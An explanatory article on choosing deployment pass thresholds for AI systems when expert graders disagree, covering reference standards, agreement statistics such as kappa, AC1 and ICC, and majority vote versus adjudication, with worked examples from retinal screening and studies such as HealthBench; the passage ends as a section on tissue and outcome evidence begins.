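# Choosing pass thresholds for AI when expert judges disagree

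## What a pass threshold is and why expert disagreement complicates it

A pass threshold is the level of performance that an AI system must show before an organisation may deploy it for a given use. A hospital, for instance, might refuse to let software screen photographs of the eye unless it catches at least 90% of the patients who need a specialist. Measuring that percentage requires a list of right answers, which many tasks don't have. For example, no instrument measures whether a chatbot gave a patient good advice. The usual substitute is to have qualified experts label or grade the cases, but experts disagree with one another.

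Expert judges often disagree. HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI, includes physicians' judgments of whether an AI's reply to a medical question met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of its 29,511 cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, now faces this problem with generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, which does not commit the agency to any policy. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the proposals include pass thresholds, called acceptance criteria, that developers set before testing. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests a comparison with the consensus of a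 panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, both of which require turning differing opinions into one standard.

### Scoring against a reference standard

Evaluators score an AI against a set of labels called the reference standard. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and leaves the choice of method to medical opinion and practice. Even the best available method can be wrong. It also has to be independent of the system under test, which is not always the case. Critics of *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of AI software for X-rays of cats and dogs, pointed out that the study took the majority opinion as the correct answer and counted the AI's own opinion in that majority.

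The FDA's guidance gives an example with 220 people, of whom 51 have a condition and 169 do not. The new test is positive for 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, is 86.3%. It is negative for 168 of the 169, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative, is 99.4%. Its accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is 212 out of 220, or 96.4%. Evaluators usually want sensitivity and specificity because accuracy can be high even when a test misses many people with the condition, in this case about one in seven.

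### The pass threshold and the operating point

Screening software typically gives each case a score, say from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose the score at which it classifies a case as positive. This cut-off is called the operating point. People sometimes call it a threshold too, and confuse it with the pass threshold, which determines whether the software may be used to sort patients at all.

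For example, a hospital might test software that reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and picks out patients who should see a specialist. The test uses 1,000 photographs, one per patient. Suppose for now we know that 200 of these patients need a specialist and 800 do not. With the operating point at 0.5, the software correctly refers 170 of the 200 and wrongly refers 40 of the 800, for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. With the operating point at 0.3, it refers 188 of the 200 and 120 of the 800, so sensitivity rises to 94% and specificity falls to 85%.

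If the hospital's pass threshold is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%, the same software fails at 0.5 and passes at 0.3, even though its accuracy drops from 93% to 86.8%. A pass therefore holds only for the operating point the evaluators tested. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers who offer a choice of operating points to specify how they selected them given the device's intended use.

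### Three experts and 1,000 photographs

In practice nobody hands the hospital the truth. It hires three experts, and each of them labels all 1,000 photographs "refer" or "do not refer" without seeing the others' answers. Their votes come out like this:

| Experts who would refer the patient | Photographs |
|---|---|
| All three | 147 |
| Two | 70 |
| One | 200 |
| None | 583 |

The panel is fictional. Each expert correctly classifies 90% of the photographs of diseased eyes and 90% of those of healthy eyes. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one expert does not make another more likely to make the same mistake. The counts are the expected values under these assumptions, rounded to whole cases. All three experts agree on 730 photographs and split two to one on the other 270.

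Disagreement in this panel is fairly low and evenly spread. Any two members differ on 180 photographs, or 18%, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench, where nearly every case had exactly two graders. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, three experts classified archived images from 115 heart-surgery patients who had received an injection to numb the chest wall. They were unanimous on only 70, or 61%, compared with 73% in the example. The dissents were also uneven, with one expert outvoted 8 times, another 17 times and the third 20 times. A senior expert who had access to the three votes set the final labels and sided with the majority in every case, so those labels can't independently confirm who was right.

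### Four causes of disagreement

The right response to disagreement depends on why the experts differ, which the vote counts do not show. Some disagreements are slips, where an expert misses something faint or clicks the wrong box and would correct the label on a second look. *Domain-specific AI segmentation of IMPDH2 rod/ring structures in mouse embryonic stem cells* scored a model against a microscopy expert's outlines of tiny rings and rods in images of cells. In one image, the model picked out a ring-like structure that the expert had left unmarked but that is visible in the original picture at higher exposure. The researchers concede that some of the model's supposed errors may not be errors. Adding more readers helps correct slips, because independent slips seldom fall on the same case. In the running example, all three experts make the same mistake on about one of the thousand photographs.

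Experts can also see the same thing and apply different standards to it. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Search Tool for Patients*, five experts each marked the same 60 ChatGPT answers about orthodontics on a five-point scale. One expert gave the top mark to 42 answers and another gave it to 2. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the experts' average marks and took this as a sign of consensus, but those two experts' averages differed by a full point (4.53 and 3.53). If the pass threshold were a top mark on half the answers, ChatGPT would pass with the first expert as grader and fail with the second.

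Each expert in effect applies their own pass threshold. Adding more experts does little to fix this, because the panel's verdict then depends on how many of its members are strict. The experts need a common grading guide, with worked examples of borderline cases, before they start. How much this matters varies by task. In HealthBench, where the physicians judged against written criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variance in the labels to differences between individual physicians.

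In other cases, the evidence does not settle the answer. Pathologists who examine breast biopsies reach the expected diagnosis about 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. When the same pathologist read the same atypia slide twice, the two diagnoses matched only 53% of the time. (Borgohain and Mariathas cite both results from earlier studies.) A second reading corrects a careless mistake, but here it often just produced a different answer. Adding more readers would show more precisely how divided pathologists are, but the patient's condition would remain as uncertain as before. It is more useful to get more evidence, such as another test, the patient's history or a year of follow-up. If none is available, it is better to record the case as unresolved than to force a label on it.

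HealthBench provides some support for focusing on missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of the cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of the cases without any such uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of the cases in which medicine has no firm answer, almost the same as the baseline, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good reply to an open question expresses the doubt. This evidence is limited, since the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not trace most of the rest to any feature they tested.

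Finally, experts may hold different views of what good practice is. For example, a man might write to a medical chatbot at night about mild tightness in his chest. Two physicians agree that a heart attack is unlikely, but one still wants the chatbot to send him to the emergency department at once. The other wants it to ask more questions first, because sending in everyone like him would crowd the department and worsen care for sicker patients. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most on the criteria for seeking context (30.0% of cases) and emergency referrals (25.8%). According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper treats both over-referral and under-referral as harms, which leaves open how to weigh one against the other.

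Somebody with the authority to decide, such as a medical society or the hospital itself, has to settle the disagreement, because no further scan or blood test will. The decision then has to go into the grading instructions. The alternative is to report a separate score for each school of thought. A majority vote would also produce an answer, but it would depend on whom the hospital had happened to hire.

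Evaluators often settle disagreements by vote and leave them out of their results. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists labelled dental X-rays independently, discussed the cases on which they differed and settled the rest by two votes to one. The researchers described formal tests of the radiologists' consistency as "not applicable" because the standard rested on consensus. Without such tests, a label that all three gave independently looks the same as one decided by two votes to one. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks how much the clinicians varied, how the developer combined their opinions and how much uncertainty remains in the reference standard. The wording may change, since AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next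 year*).

### What 90% agreement can mean

Suppose the hospital scores its retinal software against one of its three experts, who is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 photographs, and the two agree on 900. The software may be right every time and differ from the expert only on those 100, in which case its true accuracy would be 100%. Or it may repeat all 100 of the expert's mistakes, having learned from that expert's labels, and add 100 of its own, in which case its true accuracy would be 80%. The agreement score is 90% in both cases because it mixes the software's errors with the expert's.

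Raising the threshold can let a worse system pass while a better one fails. If the hospital requires 95% agreement, the flawless system fails because its agreement ceiling, the agreement with experts that a perfectly accurate model would reach, is 90%. A system that copies all the expert's mistakes and adds 50 of its own scores 95% and passes, although its true accuracy is 85%.

A rare condition can also produce the same number. If experts refer one patient in ten, software that never refers anyone agrees with them 90% of the time. Partly for this reason, the FDA discourages developers from relying on overall agreement alone. It gives the same warning about Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

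In the same 2007 guidance, the FDA says that when a new test agrees poorly with a fallible comparison method, the new test may be worse or better than that method, and there is "no statistical solution" to finding out which. It therefore reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. The FDA asks developers without one to do the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement. Mermel (2021) applies this rule to medical AI in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary of that article, when experts' labels are only 70% reproducible, an AI's agreement with them can fall anywhere between 40% and 100%.

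In *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*, 13 experts each measured 200 heart images twice, and the researchers used the middle of the experts' opinions as the reference. The AI's measurements of the heart's main pumping chamber varied around that reference with a standard deviation of 3.5 mm, compared with 4.4 mm for individual experts. If the researchers had used a single expert as the reference, that expert's variation would have counted against the AI. But even the combined reference would not reveal an error that most of the 13 experts shared.

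An agreement score thus cannot tell the hospital whether to deploy the software until the hospital knows something about the experts behind it. Getting from their labels to a defensible pass threshold takes a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. how to measure the experts' disagreement and find out which causes lie behind it;
2. how to build a reference standard from labels that are sometimes wrong, including when to have experts re-examine a disputed case together (adjudication);
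3. how to read an agreement score when the AI may be better than its graders;
4. what level to demand, whether a fixed floor or the measured performance of experts on the same cases, and how to weigh a missed patient against a false alarm;
5. whether the AI may take the place of one of the experts;
6. how to write the pass rule, with enough cases to rule out luck and a policy for those on which the experts never come to agree;
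7. what to do when the work is too hard for experts to check reliably;
8. how quickly to release a system that has passed, and under whose supervision.

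## Measuring how far the experts disagree, and why

Before testing any software, the hospital can run a small study of its own experts. Each expert labels the same cases under the same written instructions, without seeing the other experts' labels, the software's output or what later happened to the patient. An expert who knows a colleague's answer tends to move towards it, which inflates agreement. Weeks later, each expert labels some of the same cases again, in a new order and with nothing marking them as repeats. The hospital then calculates how often the experts agree overall, how often each pair agrees and how often each expert repeats an earlier label. It does the same for each type of case.

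Medical studies already do much of this. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, two radiologists read breast scans without knowing the outcomes or each other's readings, and a pathologist re-read the biopsy slides eight weeks later. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, measured agreement among all three readers, within each pair, and between first and second readings. The pairwise figures matter because a good average can hide one expert who disagrees with the others.

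Agreement also varies with the question, so a single figure for the whole task can hide differences. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists judged 146 microscope images of breast tissue taken during surgery. They gave the same answer for 97.3% of the images when judging whether a tumour was present, but for only 84.2% when judging whether the image contained an artefact, such as a blur or a fold.

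### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same label. Each pair of the hospital's three experts agrees on 820 of the 1,000 photographs, so each pair's raw agreement is 82%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the experts labelled at random. Each of them refers about 260 of the 1,000 patients. Two people who each picked 260 photographs blindly would both refer about 68 patients and both pass over about 548, and so would agree on 61.5% of the photographs. Cohen's kappa, the most popular chance-corrected statistic, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the experts covered:

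kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the hospital's experts, kappa is (0.820 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as random labelling would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Each of these experts is right 90% of the time, so experts can be good at their job and still have a kappa near 0.5.

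The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presents it as a more stable coefficient for data in which agreement is high. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no labels, where p is the experts' average share of yes answers, the term is:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

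With p at 0.26, chance agreement is 0.385, and AC1 is (0.820 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or 0.71. For tasks with more than two categories, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) calculates chance agreement as the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

The same labels have now given 0.82, 0.53 and 0.71. The two corrected figures differ because nobody can observe chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it depends on a model of how the experts would have labelled without any real agreement. In kappa's model, each expert labels every case at random but keeps their usual share of yes answers, while in Gwet's model experts guess on only some cases. The choice of model matters little when yes and no are about equally common, but a great deal when one is rare.

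### The kappa paradox

Suppose two experts judge whether 100 chatbot answers are acceptable. Both accept 90, only the first accepts another five, and only the second accepts the last five. Their raw agreement is 0.90.

Each expert said yes to 95 of the 100 answers. If each had chosen those 95 at random, we would expect them to agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the answers. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The chance term for AC1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, which gives an AC1 of about 0.89. Statisticians use the term "kappa paradox" for results like this, where the experts agree on most answers but kappa is low, in this case slightly below the zero expected from random answers.

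*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that kappa's baseline treats all the labels as if the experts had assigned them at random, which nobody believes. Kraemer and colleagues replied that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. The example supports their reply. Each expert rejected five answers, but they never rejected the same one, so these data don't show that they can recognise an unacceptable answer. Two people who said yes to a random 95% of the answers without reading them would be expected to score about 0.90 on AC1, slightly more than the experts did.

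AC1 therefore does not resolve the paradox. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate. If the pass threshold limits how many unacceptable answers a chatbot may give, the low kappa is the more useful warning, because each expert accepted every answer the other rejected. Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the four counts behind the coefficients (here 90, 5, 5 and 0). They can also add cases that are likely to be rejected, so that the experts have more chances to agree on a rejection.

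But adding such cases changes the coefficients. The table shows what the coefficients for two of the hospital's experts would be if the mix of patients changed while the experts' accuracy stayed at 90%.

| Patients who need a specialist | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

Real data show the same pattern. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct in 84.7% of 568 cases, but kappa was 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the lopsided labels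 and use AC1 as their main measure.

The results for AI-written criticisms suggest that relying on AC1 instead of kappa loses information. Raw agreement on those 340 criticisms was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, both only slightly higher than for human-written criticisms, but kappa was 0.47 rather than 0.12. Scientists rejected about one human-written criticism in ten. If the two scientists rejected equally many, a kappa of 0.12 implies that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time. For AI-written criticisms, the same calculation gives slightly more than half. Anyone who wants to cap the number of false criticisms an AI reviewer may make needs to know how often experts agree that a criticism is incorrect, and AC1 barely reflects this.

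### Why "substantial" is a poor pass mark

Researchers often translate these coefficients into words. On the most common scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch chose the cut-offs themselves and offered no evidence for them. On another scale, agreement from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good".

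"Substantial" agreement is an unreliable requirement for trusting a panel's labels, because whether a panel meets it depends on how common the illness is and which statistic is used. With the same skill, the hospital's experts would have substantial agreement by kappa in a clinic where half the patients are ill, and slight agreement in one where 2% are. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is substantial. Kim and colleagues apply the Landis and Koch scale to both statistics, so the same judgements of human-written criticisms come out as both "slight" and "almost perfect". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against using the Landis and Koch labels for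 AC1 at all.

A minimum kappa can exclude a question even when experts agree on it more often than on one that passes. In *Towards a New Standard*, pathologists agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for examination in 98.6% of images, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed on whether a tumour was present in 97.3%, with a kappa of 0.942. A hospital that required a kappa of 0.70 would therefore exclude only the suitability question. Small studies also give imprecise estimates of kappa. For artefacts, the pathologists' kappa was 0.355, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.143 to 0.547, which spans slight to moderate agreement.

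Geijer and colleagues note that the same level of agreement can be enough in one setting and too low in another. It is more useful to check whether the disagreement would change the decision. The hospital can do this by scoring the software against each of its three experts. If the software passes against one and fails against another, the result depends on who did the grading, even if kappa is substantial.

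### Grades and measurements

When experts give grades or measurements, a difference of one point should count for less than a difference of four. Krippendorff's alpha lets the evaluator decide how heavily to count each size of difference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the cases. It works with any number of experts and with missing labels, so it is convenient when each expert has time for only some of the cases. It does not distinguish an expert who is always harsher than the others from one who is erratic.

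The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the cases. The rest comes from differences between the experts and from random error. The single-expert ICC describes how far one can rely on one expert's grade, and the panel-mean ICC does the same for the average of several. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the second figure is normally higher. For a panel of k experts:

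panel-mean ICC = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Evaluators also have to choose between measuring consistency and measuring absolute agreement. If one expert always grades exactly a point lower than another, they are perfectly consistent but never agree. Consistency is enough to decide which of two chatbots is better. A pass threshold such as "an average grade of at least 4" requires absolute agreement, because the harsher expert could fail a chatbot that the other would pass. Geijer and colleagues urge researchers to report which version they used, since the versions give different results for the same grades.

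The following table is a simplified form of their recommendations.

| Type of label | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories, from two experts | Cohen's kappa, AC1 |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories, from three or more experts | Fleiss' kappa (a version for larger panels), Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa for two experts; ICC, Krippendorff's alpha or AC2 (AC1 for grades) for larger panels |
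| Measurements | ICC, Krippendorff's alpha |

The list leaves out ordinary correlation because it ignores constant differences between experts. If one expert always scores a point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but that point matters when setting a pass threshold.

### Psychiatrists grading answers about mental health

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, applied these statistics to a task where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists independently graded every reply on eight five-point scales, such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm. Before grading, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

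The pooled single-expert ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the grades reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raised the ICC to 0.525. By the formula above, a panel would need nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the level that Jafari's team counts as excellent.

Reliability was lowest on the scales most directly related to safety. The single-expert ICC was 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (whether a reply made the AI's limits clear), 0.161 for the likelihood of harm and 0.186 for its severity. The highest figure, for active listening, was only 0.295. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies on attention deficit disorder, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points. Jafari and colleagues emphasize this contrast, but the results for the safety scales are stronger evidence,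 because the difference is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

A low ICC can arise for the same reason as the kappa paradox, when the cases hardly differ. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, leaving little variation for a colleague's grades to match. But the experts also disagreed widely. Another psychiatrist gave 170 of the replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for the scale was −0.203, so grades for the same reply differed more than they would have if all the grades had been shuffled at random.

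In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of the two grades reflects a standard neither psychiatrist holds. A larger panel would make the average more stable, but would not make it a standard that any panelist holds.

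The amount of disagreement also depended on which model had written the replies. On boundaries, the average deviation was 0.921 points for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. A figure from one system may not apply to another, so an organisation should measure its experts' agreement on output from the system it plans to deploy.

### Telling the four causes apart

The agreement statistics show how much experts disagree. To find out why, evaluators need other evidence from the same study. Slips, different standards, missing evidence and different views of good practice tend to leave different traces:

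| Cause | Same expert, second reading | Share of yes answers | Where the disagreements fall | Reasons the experts give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Expert corrects the label | Similar | Scattered | "I missed that" |
| Different standards | Label stays, except near the cut-off | Different | Borderline cases | Same findings, different cut-off |
| Missing or unclear evidence | Label changes either way | Often similar | Certain kinds of case | "I can't tell from this" |
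| Different views of good practice | Label stays | Similar or different | Certain kinds of question | Different aims or rules |

Repeat readings help show whether experts disagree because of random error or because of lasting differences between them. Suppose each of the hospital's experts reads 100 of the photographs again. If every reading has an independent 10% chance of error, an expert will contradict their own earlier label on about 18 of the 100, as often as two experts contradict each other. In that case, the experts have no lasting differences to explain. If an expert contradicts only two earlier labels, most of the disagreement between experts comes from something stable, such as different standards.

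In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course examined 15 lung cancer samples on two days and judged what share of the tumour cells in each carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Across 4,441 pairs of first and second readings, they agreed with themselves 95.9% of the time on whether the share reached 1% and 91.4% of the time on whether it reached 50%. Some may have remembered their first answers because there were few samples and the gap was short, so the true rates could be lower.

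Unstable labels can come from carelessness or from unclear evidence, and comparing different types of case helps to distinguish the two. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read the same breast biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% for atypia. The same pathologists are unlikely to be that much more careless with one kind of slide, so unclear evidence is the likelier explanation for the drop.

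Comparing how often each expert answers yes shows differences in strictness. *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance* compared eye specialists who looked for "plus disease", a dangerous change in the blood vessels of premature babies' eyes. British readers found it in an average of 14.1 of the 42 eye examinations, and readers from Australia and New Zealand in 8.5. Readers within each group also varied widely. *SmartPlus*, which describes software for measuring the same condition, attributes the disagreement mainly to specialists using different cut-offs for a condition that varies along a continuous scale.

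The direction of the disagreements shows whether one expert is stricter than another. When two of the hospital's experts differ on 180 photographs, each refers the patient in about 90 of them, so neither is stricter. In the mental health study, the most generous psychiatrist gave the higher grade in 52% of comparisons with the least generous one and the lower grade in 15%. Before calling anyone strict, evaluators should check that all the experts use the scale in the same direction. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later interpret high scores on the harm scales as more harm. It is therefore unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries was also the most worried about harm.

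Experts who differ only in strictness give higher or lower grades but look for the same things. One psychiatrist's grades for empathy and for boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were much less so (0.40). A difference in strictness would not easily produce that gap, which suggests that the two psychiatrists understood the scales differently.

Sorting the disagreements by type of case can show where evidence is missing. In the fictional panel, the experts split on 27% of both the diseased and the healthy eyes. If 150 of the 270 splits came from the 200 darkest photographs, the hospital would do better to retake those photographs than to hire a fourth expert. Similarly, experts disagreed more on HealthBench cases that lacked context.

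Clusters are not always easy to find. Borgohain and Mariathas used simple features, such as reply length, to try to predict which HealthBench cases the physicians would disagree on. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their model would pick the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They cite an earlier study that reached 78% for photographs of the retina, so a hospital with an imaging task may find disagreement easier to predict than a company testing a chatbot.

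In neither HealthBench nor the mental health study did the same expert judge the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore cannot say how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from physicians who would contradict themselves. From the atypia results, they suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the variation that neither the physician nor the grading criterion explains, but this is a guess from a very different task. On the boundaries scale, the interviews and the long run of 2s make slips an unlikely explanation. On scales with a less extreme pattern, such as active listening, slips and differences of principle could both contribute.

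Written reasons are the most direct evidence of why experts disagree, and often the only way to tell a strict expert from one with a different idea of good practice. Experts should write them while labelling, before they know that anyone disagrees, because people who learn that they are in the minority may defend a mistake as a matter of principle. A sentence is usually enough. For example, one expert might write "small bleed near the centre, refer" about a photograph, while a second expert does not refer the patient. If the second wrote "no abnormality", one of them has probably made a mistake. "Small bleed, below my cut-off" would show that they apply different standards, and "too blurred to judge" would mean that they need a better picture. If the second wrote "small bleed, but she already sees a specialist next month", the hospital has to decide what a referral is for before it can call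 either label wrong.

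## Building a reference standard from fallible experts

The hospital needs a single label for each photograph before it can score the software. It can trust one expert, take a vote, have the experts discuss the cases they disagree on, look for evidence beyond the photograph, or estimate the right labels statistically. The FDA advises developers to construct the reference standard before they collect any samples, if possible, to keep it independent of the system under test.

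### One expert

Relying on one expert requires the fewest readings, 1,000 for 1,000 photographs, but it means assuming that the expert is always right. Each of the hospital's experts misses 20 of the 200 patients who need a specialist and refers 80 of the 800 who don't. Nearly a third of the 260 patients such an expert would refer don't need a specialist.

Assuming that the most senior expert is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Walter and Irwig make this point about senior clinicians' diagnoses in their review of ways to assess tests without an error-free standard.

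### Majority vote

If three experts are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

If three experts are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time. With five such experts, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The hospital's experts are each right 90% of the time, so if their errors are also independent, a majority of three is right on 97.2% of the photographs. For 1,000 photographs, using three experts instead of one reduces the expected number of wrong labels from 100 to 28 but requires three times as many readings.

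The calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose that one photograph in ten is misleading and every expert labels it wrongly, while on the others each expert is independently right 94.4% of the time. Each expert is still right 85% of the time overall, but a vote helps much less:

| Experts voting | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, one photograph in ten misleads everyone |
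|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

The majority can never be right more than 90% of the time, however many experts the hospital adds. The experts would also all agree on many of the misleading photographs, so the hospital could not tell from the votes that anything was wrong.

Researchers in South Korea measured how much voting helps experts by giving ten chest radiologists 100 chest X-rays (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*). Half came from patients with lung cancer confirmed by tissue examination, and half from people with normal CT scans. Deciding by majority vote, panels of three radiologists found 65.3% of the cancers on average, panels of five 66.3%, panels of seven 67.3% and panels of nine 68.0%. If the radiologists had been equally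 skilled and their misses independent, going from three voters to nine would have raised the figure from 65% to about 74%. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray, so no number of radiologists could have seen them.

Voting also works badly for findings that most experts overlook. If each of three experts has a 40% chance of noticing a faint fracture, the chance that at least two notice it is only 35%. The chance that at least one does is 78%. For such findings, evaluators can count a case as positive if any expert marks it, but this also increases false alarms. If each expert wrongly marks 5% of healthy patients, 14% of them will be marked by at least one of the three.

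### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts review the cases they disagree on after seeing each other's reasons. The method relies on the better argument usually winning. In the hospital's example, the experts would discuss 270 photographs, and each round in which all three review them adds 810 readings. The majority is wrong on 27 of those photographs, and discussion might correct most of them. It could not correct the one photograph that all three got wrong, because nobody would reopen it. If experts share many errors, discussion would miss far more of them.

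Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether discussion makes labels more reproducible. Six radiologists, in two separate panels of three, read each of 1,100 chest X-rays and looked for six kinds of abnormality. Each panel then discussed its disagreements through a website. The radiologists took turns to relabel the image and leave comments, without knowing who their colleagues were, so that nobody could win an argument by seniority. The researchers measured how well the two panels agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha:

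| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | Positive if any of the three says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

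Discussion worked best when the disagreement came from slips. When one radiologist pointed out a fracture, the others generally accepted it, which also explains why counting a fracture as present if any one radiologist reported it worked so well. In another case, two radiologists called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest's and convinced them otherwise.

The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but the labels they agreed on weren't necessarily correct. On one X-ray, some members of each panel noticed air around the lung, but after discussion one panel decided it was there and the other decided it wasn't. The second panel also labelled 25 to 66 more X-rays positive than the first for every finding except fractures. Each panel had reached agreement around its own cut-off. A hospital that hired only one panel would see its members agree,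 but wouldn't learn that another panel would have labelled dozens of patients differently.

For nodules, discussion made the two panels agree slightly less, because members of the second panel increasingly chose "hedge", an option for uncertain cases that the researchers counted as positive. Duggan and colleagues recommend accepting any single positive vote for findings that are easy to miss, and using discussion with clearly defined cut-offs for findings that are a matter of degree. When experts can see an abnormality but can't tell what it is, a majority vote may be enough, though another kind of scan may be the only way to identify it. These recommendations are based on agreement between panels, because the researchers had no CT scans to show which panel was right.

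Huh and colleagues had the correct answers to check against, and labels agreed through discussion did poorly. Two radiologists at one hospital and three at another met to agree on labels, and the two groups found 62.2% and 60.4% of the cancers, fewer than the majority votes did. Different people took part in the meetings and the votes, so the comparison does not show that discussion made anyone worse. But it does not support the idea that consensus meetings produce labels close to the truth.

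### Tissue, better scans and later outcomes

A tissue sample, a more detailed scan or a later outcome can reveal disease that the experts could not see in the picture.

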